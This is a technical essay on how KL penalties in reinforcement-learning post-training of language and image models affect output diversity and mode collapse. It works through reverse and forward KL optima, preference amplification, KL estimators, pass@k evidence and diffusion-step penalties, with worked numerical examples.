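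The usual illustration of the rule fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A bell curve can't match both peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability where the target has almost none, so the best fit sits on one peak. Forward KL heavily penalises missing any part of the target, so the best fit stretches across both peaks and the gap between them. But if the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match the target, minimising either divergence recovers the target. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this with a distribution that could take any shape over a list of outcomes, and both directions reproduced both peaks. A large language model is closer to this flexible case than to a bell curve.

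The rule also concerns the divergence from the distribution one is trying to match. The KL penalty measures the divergence from the base model, which is not what training is trying to match. Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, training maximises

expected reward − β KL(π₀‖π).

Only two parts of this depend on π: the expected reward Σ π(y) r(y), and β Σ π₀(y) ln π(y). Adding a Lagrange multiplier Λ to make the probabilities sum to one and setting the derivative for each output to zero gives r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) = Λ, so the optimum is

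π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Λ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model, so a forward KL penalty does no more than a reverse one to make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

The two optima differ more when rewards are unequal. This table gives both for the four-output example.

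| β | A or B, reverse KL | D, reverse KL | A or B, forward KL | D, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | more than 0.999999 | 0.035 | 0.96 |

Forward KL does cover more, to some extent. At β = 0.1 the good answers still appear 3.5% of the time, because their probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities at β = 0.001 is about 200 to 1 with forward KL and e¹⁰⁰ to 1 with reverse KL. Even at 200 to 1, a user who asked ten times would probably see only one answer.

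At β = 1, however, the forward penalty makes the exploit seven times as common as the reverse penalty does. Moving half of all probability onto D produces a forward KL of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however rare D was. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward-penalised optimum can include outputs that the base model never produces, if they score higher than everything it does produce. If the base model in the example never produced D, and C had a probability of 0.30 instead, the forward-penalised optimum at β = 1 would still produce D 55% of the time, while the reverse penalty would rule it out.

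GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Minimising forward KL to the Gibbs target would mean supervised training on samples from that target. They suggest that methods which sample many answers and train on the high-scoring ones can be seen as approximating this. They also note that some implementations of GRPO may have penalised forward KL by accident.

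### How preference data amplifies majorities

When the reward comes from people's choices, reward differences reflect how far people agree. Developers usually fit such rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ).

If 80% of people prefer y₁, the odds are 4 to 1, so the fitted rewards differ by ln 4. If the base model gives both answers equal probability, the ratio formula makes y₁ more likely than y₂ by a factor of exp((ln 4)/β), which is 4 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the factor is 4, and the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. At β = 0.1 the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

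*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives this example and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum but trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the target gives the majority's answer when the base model is neutral.

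| Share of people who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues discuss a survey question on the best way to reduce income inequality, with hypothetical support of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% for four policies. With a neutral base model and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum would name the most popular policy more than 99.99% of the time, although 45% of respondents preferred a different one. The researchers extend the argument to style, writing that even if people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimum will use one of them nearly all the time. This depends on β, since a 51–49 split becomes only 60–40 at β = 0.1 and nearly total only towards the bottom of the range of β they consider.

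In an earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give a different account of how minority views disappear. They use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences, and they trace it to the base model. At β = 1, the target matches people's preferences only if the base model is equally likely to produce either answer. If 80% of people prefer y₁ but the base model produces y₂ 99 times as often, the target gives y₁ only about 4% of the time, so even a majority preference can be nearly lost. Better preference data would not help, because the reward in this example already describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family, the f-divergences, does not solve the problem.

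These accounts are easy to confuse because both involve an answer that nearly vanishes, but changing β affects them in opposite ways. As β increases, the optimum moves from exaggerating the raters' preferences to preserving the base model's distribution. At β = 0.1, the 80% majority outweighs the lopsided base model, and y₁ appears 99.99% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly base models assign probability by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text falls roughly exponentially as it gets longer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether minority views vanish, which depends on the total probability of all the wordings that express them.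 For example, a model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, and still recommend tea as often as coffee.

The KL penalty is only partly responsible for the loss of diversity that Slocum and colleagues attribute to it. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model trained without a regulariser would always give the answer that 51% of people prefer. In the 80–20 case, the minority answer keeps any probability only because of the penalty. The exponent 1/β is large because the penalty is weak compared with the reward. The penalty contributes the base ratio, so it is responsible when equally good answers keep the unequal probabilities they had in the base model.

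### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters add to the problem by preferring familiar text. They cite findings from psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily read statements as truer. They use the base model's log probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

r(y) = true reward + α ln π₀(y),

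leaving out a noise term that does not depend on the answer. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Substituting this into the Gibbs target gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(true reward/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The base probability now has an exponent greater than 1, so among answers with the same true reward, common ones become even more likely relative to rare ones than they were in the base model. The KL penalty has one part that favours outputs likely under the base model and another that acts as an entropy bonus. When both have weight β, answers with the same true reward keep their base ratio, but typicality bias raises the first weight to β + α and leaves the second at β.

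Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

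With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7. In the four-output example, A would then be about 460 times as likely as B instead of 2.5 times. This probably exaggerates the effect on real text, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Suppose two equally good answers are each 100 tokens long, and one is more likely by 0.1 nats per token. On the per-token measure, typicality adds 0.057 to the likelier answer's reward, which at β = 0.1 makes that answer 1.8 times as likely as it would otherwise be. On the whole-answer measure, typicality adds 5.7, and the factor is e⁵⁷. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it sharpens the distribution.

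Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. The more typical response may be clearer or better organised, and raters who call it more helpful could be right. If their preference is a bias, it is hard for a KL penalty to correct, because the base model already favours the outputs that raters overrate. More data would not remove the bias either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward that predicts raters perfectly can preserve their liking for conventional text.

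### Whether the objective is "designed to collapse"

GX-Chen and colleagues' title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is stronger than their results. They show that the target distribution can have several modes under either direction of KL, depending on β, the rewards and the base model. With Bradley–Terry rewards, β = 1 and a neutral base model, the target is exactly as varied as people's preferences. If two correct answers have the same reward and the same probability under the base model, the target gives them equal probability at every β.

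GX-Chen and colleagues' case of equal rewards isn't really a loss of diversity. If we remove the exploit from the four-output example and let β go to zero, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.60 nats, but only because the bad answer C disappears. They count a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so a model can fail their test without becoming less varied among its good answers, and the base model may fail it too.

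That test probably suits drug discovery, one of GX-Chen and colleagues' applications, because a chemist wants many different promising molecules. For other uses, a developer may want to keep the base model's ratios. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and judged the answers partly by how closely their frequencies matched those in a large collection of web text. By that standard, a model should name California more often than states that are mentioned less, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues' standard would have it name all fifty equally often. Slocum and colleagues want the proportions to match people's preferences, which could differ from both.

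Ratios of base-model probabilities also contain information that the reward lacks. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, which removed the base model from the objective. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each step, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They attribute this to the fact that nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model does not score them reliably. The increase was much smaller in Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty. Still, a method that ignores base probabilities needs some other way to keep the text readable.

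Exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for some of their experiments, and they cite work suggesting that much of this was random error. If so, a small β works like a majority vote and removes noise. In their tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models overtook it only on hard problems with many attempts at each. They illustrate the benefit of variety with a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates, although 60% of the preferred solutions use another method. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral base model, the target distribution would produce a solution using coordinates about once in 59 attempts. A user who sampled 128 answers would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one, but a single answer would almost certainly use the wrong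 method.

The KL-penalised objective can't account for all the diversity that real models lose during post-training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu-3, an open family of models with a published checkpoint for each training stage. Their score, based on how different the poems are in meaning, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before any preference training, at a stage with no reward to maximise. Much of the lost variety was also recoverable, since asking the DPO model for several poems with a probability for each raised the score to about 30%.

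Similarly, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when asked to choose uniformly. The paper attributes this to instruction-focused training after pretraining, but that training usually has several stages, and the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the KL-penalised one. Training also doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the right level whether it starts too high or too low.

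GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on open-ended questions with a learned reward. After ordinary GRPO training, measured diversity of wording rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. These changes are modest, and far smaller than the factors of e¹⁰⁰ that the formula can produce.

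The collapse was much clearer in a simpler task. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across values of β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the Gibbs target keeps the base model's ratio between them at every β. A run that never produces 2 is less diverse than the target, unless the base model almost never produced 2, and a run that settles on 2 has converged on the number that is less likely under the target. The drift that Sinha and colleagues described, in which training favours whichever good answer is currently more common, would explain both results better than the shape of the optimum does.

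## Whether training language models reaches the KL-regularised optimum

In GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, models that settled on a single number were less varied than the Gibbs target, so a narrow model doesn't prove that the penalised objective favours narrow models. The network may be unable to represent the target, or training may stop at a model that scores worse on the objective than others the network could represent. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with 0/1 rewards, where the target is easy to describe.

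### How a limited network can favour narrow answers

Let p₀ be the share of the base model's answers that are correct. Dymetman shows that under a 0/1 reward the Gibbs target's share of correct answers is

μ = p₀ exp(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(1/β)).

For the target to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.46 if the base model is right half the time, and about 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time. As β goes to zero, μ goes to one and the target approaches the filtered model, which keeps all the base model's correct answers in their original proportions.

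Of all the models that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. For any such model q,

KL(q‖π₀) = ln(1/p₀) + KL(q‖filtered model).

Unlike plain reward maximisation, the KL penalty thus gives the filtered model an advantage over a model that has memorised one correct answer. But the advantage is only β × KL(q‖filtered model). Suppose one answer makes up 1% of the base model's correct answers. A model that always gives that answer is 4.6 nats from the filtered model, which lowers its objective by 0.0046 at β = 0.001. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point would outweigh that.

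This matters because, according to Dymetman, the network usually can't represent the filtered model, which would give it both full accuracy and full variety. To match the filtered model, a language model would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. He cites proofs that for some simple checkers no standard language model can do this. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, since the network only has to make the right next token likely at each position.

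He illustrates the consequence with five possible outputs, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three outputs are correct. The table compares four models that training might produce, with distance measured by total variation.

| Model | Output probabilities | Share correct | Distance from filtered model | Reverse KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
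| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Near copy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided model | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Always the first output | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.30 |

The lopsided model is correct 5 percentage points more often than the near copy, and its divergence is 0.78 nats higher. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective when β is below about 0.064 (0.05/0.78). Below about 0.038, even the model that always gives the first output scores higher than the near copy. The filtered model scores higher than all of them when β is small, but training can't produce it if the network can't represent it.

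The example shows that a weak penalty can rank a narrow model above a varied one when neither is the optimum. How often this happens in practice depends on how close a large network can get to the filtered model, which we can't learn from an example with five fixed candidates.

### What the toy network could have done

Dymetman also trained a network small enough for him to compute everything exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model generates a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained network predicts the third token from the second alone, so it can't use the first. He started from the base model and maximised the penalised objective by gradient ascent.

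| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. With a weak penalty, the trained network ended at a distance of about 0.67 from it, although the same network could have come within about 0.37. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated base models. Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the network's limits, which prevented it from matching the filtered model.

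For this network to always be correct, its second token must determine the first, so it can produce at most three different sequences. It can do this by picking the first token at random and copying it twice, which gives 000, 111 and 222. The network's limits therefore explain why it lost six of the nine correct sequences, but not why it also lost 111 and 222. A network that keeps all three in their base proportions is always correct and is closer to the base model than one that always produces 000. It therefore scores higher at every β, but gradient ascent did not find it.

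A further test supports this reading. Dymetman gave the network access to all the earlier tokens so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when β was small. When he started training from the solution for a moderate β, the collapse was much smaller. The two runs had the same objective and differed only in their starting point, so the final collapse must have depended on the path that training took.

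The four-output example suggests why a weak KL penalty fails to correct the drift that Sinha and colleagues described. With the exploit removed, that drift can make the good answer A about 29 times as likely as the good answer B, up from 2.5 times. The penalty then favours B, but the difference in penalised reward is only β ln(29/2.5), or about 2.5β. At β = 0.0001 that is 0.00025, compared with a difference of 1 between a right answer and a wrong one. The model learns to avoid wrong answers long before the penalty visibly changes the balance between A and B.

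Varied models can also be less accurate. The toy network that best matched the filtered model in forward KL was right only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. Dymetman recommends training methods that reward coverage of the filtered model, such as those of Kruszewski and colleagues. In this case, though, a developer might reasonably prefer the collapsed network.

### How training estimates the penalty

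Even a network that could represent the target might miss it because training uses the wrong gradient. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it from sampled answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common formulas. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model. The estimators are

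K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average, because ρ averages one over the trained model's own samples. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

However, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Adjusting the network's weights changes the average penalty by changing both the penalty on each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Standard software computes only the first effect if a developer adds the estimate to the loss (the function that training minimises), and only the second if the developer subtracts it from the reward. Shah and colleagues worked out what this does to each estimator, then trained language models with all four combinations of estimator and placement.

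| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages zero, unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, accuracy collapses | Gradient of a forward KL at each token, stable training |

Using K1 in the loss adds noise but exerts no average pull towards the base model, whatever the value of β. The term's gradient comes only from the model's log probability, and that gradient averages to zero over the model's own samples because the probabilities have to sum to one. A developer could raise β a hundredfold, see no benefit and wrongly conclude that KL penalties don't work.

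GRPO popularised using K3 in the loss. Its gradient is that of a forward KL penalty applied token by token, so this training doesn't aim at the Gibbs target, even if the stated objective uses a reverse KL. This probably isn't the main cause of lost diversity with 0/1 rewards, because when an answer is a single token, the optimum under a forward KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded answers in their base proportions.

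Shah and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With K3 in the reward, accuracy partially or completely collapsed at every β. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at all but one. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative gain in accuracy with Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions unlike the training data. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Among stable runs, a smaller β generally gave higher accuracy. These comparisons show that the choice of estimator affects accuracy, but they don't test whether the correct estimator preserves variety.

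They also found that a penalty can stabilise training. Large training runs often save time by learning from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Some of these runs became unstable without a penalty, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept them stable. In one set of experiments, β was only 0.005.

A gradient estimate that is correct on average still depends on which answers the model samples. If a correct answer's probability has fallen to one in 1,000, about 98% of groups of 16 samples won't contain it. If all 16 answers are identical, they have the same penalised reward, and a method that compares answers within the group learns nothing from them. The penalty can therefore slow the loss of an answer much more easily than it can bring one back.

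### When repeated attempts do worse than the base model

The best-known evidence of collapse in real language models comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With a 0/1 reward, the Gibbs target is at least as likely as the base model to solve each problem at any β, so its pass@k can't be lower than the base model's at any k. If the base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. At β = 0.1, the target would solve the same problem on the first attempt more than 99% of the time.

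Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite in trained models. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base models overtook the trained ones on pass@k as k grew. The mathematics results cover several model families, and only some of the models were trained with a KL penalty. Many of the models come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a project that applied GRPO directly to pretrained models and published its penalty settings.

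| Trained model | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7 billion parameters | β = 0.0001 | Solved 19 of 30 competition problems with repeated sampling, while its base model solved 23 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32 billion parameters | β = 0.001 | About 9 percentage points below its base model at k = 128 on the Minerva benchmark |
| DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B | None | Well ahead of their base models at k = 1, behind at large k |
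| Yue and colleagues' own GRPO runs | None | Pass@256 fell as training went on |
| The same method with a penalty | β = 0.001 | Similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 than without the penalty |

The SimpleRL-Zoo penalties are extremely weak. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the objective by 0.01, as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. GRPO further weakens a penalty in the loss because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most about 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty. These models show that a penalty this weak doesn't prevent the loss of coverage, but they provide little evidence about what β = 0.1 would do.

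They do show that training missed the Gibbs target, since the target keeps every correct answer however small β is. The large gap between pass@1 and pass@k is further evidence of this. At β = 0.001, the target would almost always solve any problem that its base model could solve even once in 1,000 attempts. Trained models fall far short of this. The comparison isn't quite fair on test problems, because training can't optimise answers to problems outside the training set, but Yue and colleagues also measured performance on the training problems.

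In their own runs without a KL penalty, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems. After 450 steps, the share of those problems it solved on the first attempt (pass@1) had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On unseen problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell further, from 69.1% to 63.9%. The last 150 steps added only 1.2 percentage points to pass@1 on these unseen problems and reduced pass@256 by 2.7 points.

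Maximising expected reward wouldn't produce the drop in pass@256 on the training problems either, because a model earns less reward on a problem it can no longer solve. The network may have become worse at some problems as a trade-off for doing better on others, or training may simply have removed its ability to solve them.

The second explanation is plausible because the runs sampled only eight answers per problem. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Those groups give GRPO no reward signal, but updates from other problems still change how the model answers this one. Consistent with this explanation, raising the number of samples from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 somewhat, though the trained model still scored below the untrained one.

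Pass@k also doesn't directly measure variety. A model that solves every problem in only one way has a perfect pass@k, so a decline means the model has settled on wrong answers to some problems. GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with the loss of good alternatives, which can happen without lowering pass@k at all. Yue and colleagues tested how much of the decline was due to lower entropy by sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random. Even when its entropy matched the base model's, it recovered only part of the lost coverage.

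The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a KL penalty preserves what the base model can do. If that claim were true, adding the penalty should have raised pass@128, but it lowered it. The Gibbs target can't explain this, because at β = 0.001 its pass@128 would be at least as high as the base model's. The result is therefore evidence against the penalty as people use it, but not against the theoretical optimum. It is a single comparison at one value of β, and I would want to see it repeated with K1 in the reward before drawing a general conclusion.

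### Dropping the penalty or resetting the base model

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. The DAPO recipe leaves it out, as does Oat-Zero, and Yue and colleagues omitted it from most of their runs to avoid constraining what the model could learn. The usual argument is that a model must move far from its base to learn long chains of reasoning, so penalising that movement is needlessly conservative.

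These runs had no KL penalty, so their collapse is not evidence against using one. Without the penalty, the objective does not favour the filtered model over a single memorised answer. A fair test needs two runs that differ only in β. For pass@k, the β = 0.001 comparison is the closest to that here.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using β = 0.0001 and K3 in the loss. They report that sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the decline in entropy, and that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining. Their starting model had already learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so staying close to it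 was more useful.

They also found that as the model moved further from its base, the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. They therefore periodically replaced the base model with a recent copy of the trained model and restarted the optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into updates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same technique in ProRL, a method by Liu and colleagues that keeps the KL penalty. According to the survey, ordinary training with a fixed base model stalls after a few hundred steps.

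In theory, if each stage between resets reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities it starts from by exp(r/β). After m stages, the total factor is exp(mr/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/m. Correct answers with equal rewards would still have the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

If a stage misses its optimum, a reset makes the error permanent. For example, if the ratio of A to B has drifted from 2.5 to 29 when the developer resets the base model, the penalty will then hold the ratio near 29. A reset can help a model keep learning, but it also removes any pull towards the answers the model has lost.

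The NVIDIA model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. In one case, validation scores began to fall towards the end of the first stage, then rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. But restarting the optimiser could have contributed to that recovery, and some later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. The gains are in pass@1, which also rose in Yue and colleagues' experiments. They show that long training with a weak penalty can work well, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the model can solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in many attempts.

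Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than the pretrained model at every k tested, unlike the models they trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained with reinforcement learning from such a checkpoint may therefore solve many problems that the pretrained model could not, even if the reinforcement learning itself made no new problems solvable.

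### Evidence from open-ended writing

With learned rewards, the Gibbs target can itself be narrow, which could also explain a loss of diversity. An influential early comparison by Kirk and colleagues, as recounted in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback gave less diverse outputs than supervised fine-tuning. This established that the loss was real, but comparing two stages of training can't show whether the optimum was narrow or training overshot it.

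*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' emotional arcs and openings became less varied after training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to training exploiting and amplifying preferences implicit in the reward, which fits the view that the objective is responsible. But how far the Gibbs target exaggerates people's preferences depends on β, so without knowing β one can't tell whether the trained model is less varied than its target.

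*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of the open model Olmo 3 that were trained differently. On creative writing, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly 100% of the base model's diversity, but it won only about half of its quality comparisons. It had no reward for creative writing, and with a constant reward the Gibbs target is the base model. The theory therefore predicts this result, though the result tests it only weakly. A version called Think lost much more diversity, including a 78% drop on a set of questions about people's values, which the paper attributes to training on the outputs of just two teacher models. Because this loss happened before reinforcement learning began, changing the KL penalty would not repair it.

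### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Separating the explanations would require knowing how varied the target is. For a 0/1 reward, that is fairly easy to find out. One can draw answers from the base model, keep every correct one, and keep each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). The kept answers are exact samples from the Gibbs target. At β = 0.1, only about one in 22,000 wrong answers is kept, so a base model that is right a tenth of the time would need about ten attempts for every sample kept.

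The experimenter would then train two copies of the base model on the same problems, one by supervised training on the target's samples and the other by reinforcement learning with the same β. The reinforcement learning would include K1 in the reward so that the gradient is correct. The experimenter would measure each copy's penalised reward and how varied its correct answers are.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
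|---|---|
| The target's own samples have little variety | The penalised objective or the base model |
| The target is varied, and the imitating copy has the higher penalised reward | Reinforcement learning missed a better model within the network's reach |
| The target is varied, and the reinforcement-learning copy has the higher penalised reward but less variety | The network can't match the target, and the objective favours a narrow substitute |

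The third result would need a further check, because imitation may not find the best varied model either. The experimenter could continue training the imitating copy by reinforcement learning at the same β. If it stayed varied and overtook the other copy in penalised reward, the starting point would be the cause, as in Dymetman's test. If it became narrower as its penalised reward rose, the network's limits would be the better explanation.

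The comparison is possible only if β is large enough. A difference of 5 nats changes the penalised reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.0005 at β = 0.0001. Detecting the smaller change against the ordinary variation in a 0/1 reward would take millions of sampled answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues' number task is a small version of this experiment, and training missed the target in nearly every run. Training also missed the target in Dymetman's similar experiment, which used a network with access to all earlier tokens. Both results suggest that with 0/1 rewards the training path causes much of the collapse, but neither experiment involved answers longer than a few tokens.

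Learned rewards are harder to test. The experimenter would have to keep each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If typical answers score 1 below the maximum, then at β = 0.1 only about one in 22,000 is kept, and the highest reward may be unknown. A practical test would use prompts with a short list of possible answers, so that the experimenter could score them all and calculate the target directly.

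## What KL penalties do in image generation

Developers can't compute the KL divergence between finished pictures, so they instead penalise changes in the steps that produce the pictures. This affects what the penalty preserves and where its optimum lies.

### How the penalty works when a picture takes many steps

A diffusion model estimates the noise remaining in an image at each of 20 or more steps and removes some of it. A flow-matching model, such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, instead predicts the direction the noisy image should move in. Ordinary flow sampling adds no further randomness, so each starting noise leads to one picture. Reinforcement learning needs randomness to learn from, so methods such as Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for these models, add fresh noise at every step and adjust the predicted direction to compensate.

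Each step then draws the next noisy image from a normal distribution. The network sets its mean, μ, and a fixed schedule sets its standard deviation, σ. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, use the fact that the KL divergence between two such distributions has an exact formula:

KL for one step = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²),

where μ₀ is the other model's mean. Developers who want to penalise distance from the base model add this up over all the steps. They don't need an estimator such as K1 or K3 at each step, because two runs of the network give the exact value.

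The formula adds up small changes across the whole image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents an image as 16,384 numbers. If training shifts the mean of each number by 1% of σ, the divergence is 0.8 nats per step, or about 20 nats over 25 steps. The divergence is the same whether the shift changes the subject of the image or only its grain.

The sum is an upper limit on the divergence between finished images, as Fan and colleagues proved. The gap between the two has a simple meaning:

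sum over steps = KL between finished images + average KL between the routes to each image.

Suppose a model starts from one of two noise samples with equal probability. From the first, the base model draws a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, and from the second it does the reverse. A trained model that swaps these probabilities still draws cats and dogs equally often, so the divergence between finished images is zero. But the penalty is based on a divergence of 1.76 nats, which comes entirely from the change in which noise leads to which image. A per-step penalty can therefore discourage changes that no user could detect.

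### How the starting noise moves the optimum

At first sight, penalising routes doesn't change the optimum. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, give the standard result. For a noisy image x at any step, let

V(x) = β ln( average of exp(r/β) over the pictures the base model would make from x ).

The optimal model then multiplies the base probability of x by exp(V(x)/β) and divides by a normalizing constant Z that is the same at every step. At the last step, V equals the reward, so the finished images follow the Gibbs target.

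At the first step, however, the formula would require the model to start more often from promising noise. Fine-tuning can't do this, because the starting noise is always drawn from the same normal distribution. The formula can therefore hold exactly only if every starting noise is equally promising. Otherwise, the model can at best reach a separate Gibbs target for each starting noise, and the finished pictures follow a mixture of these targets.

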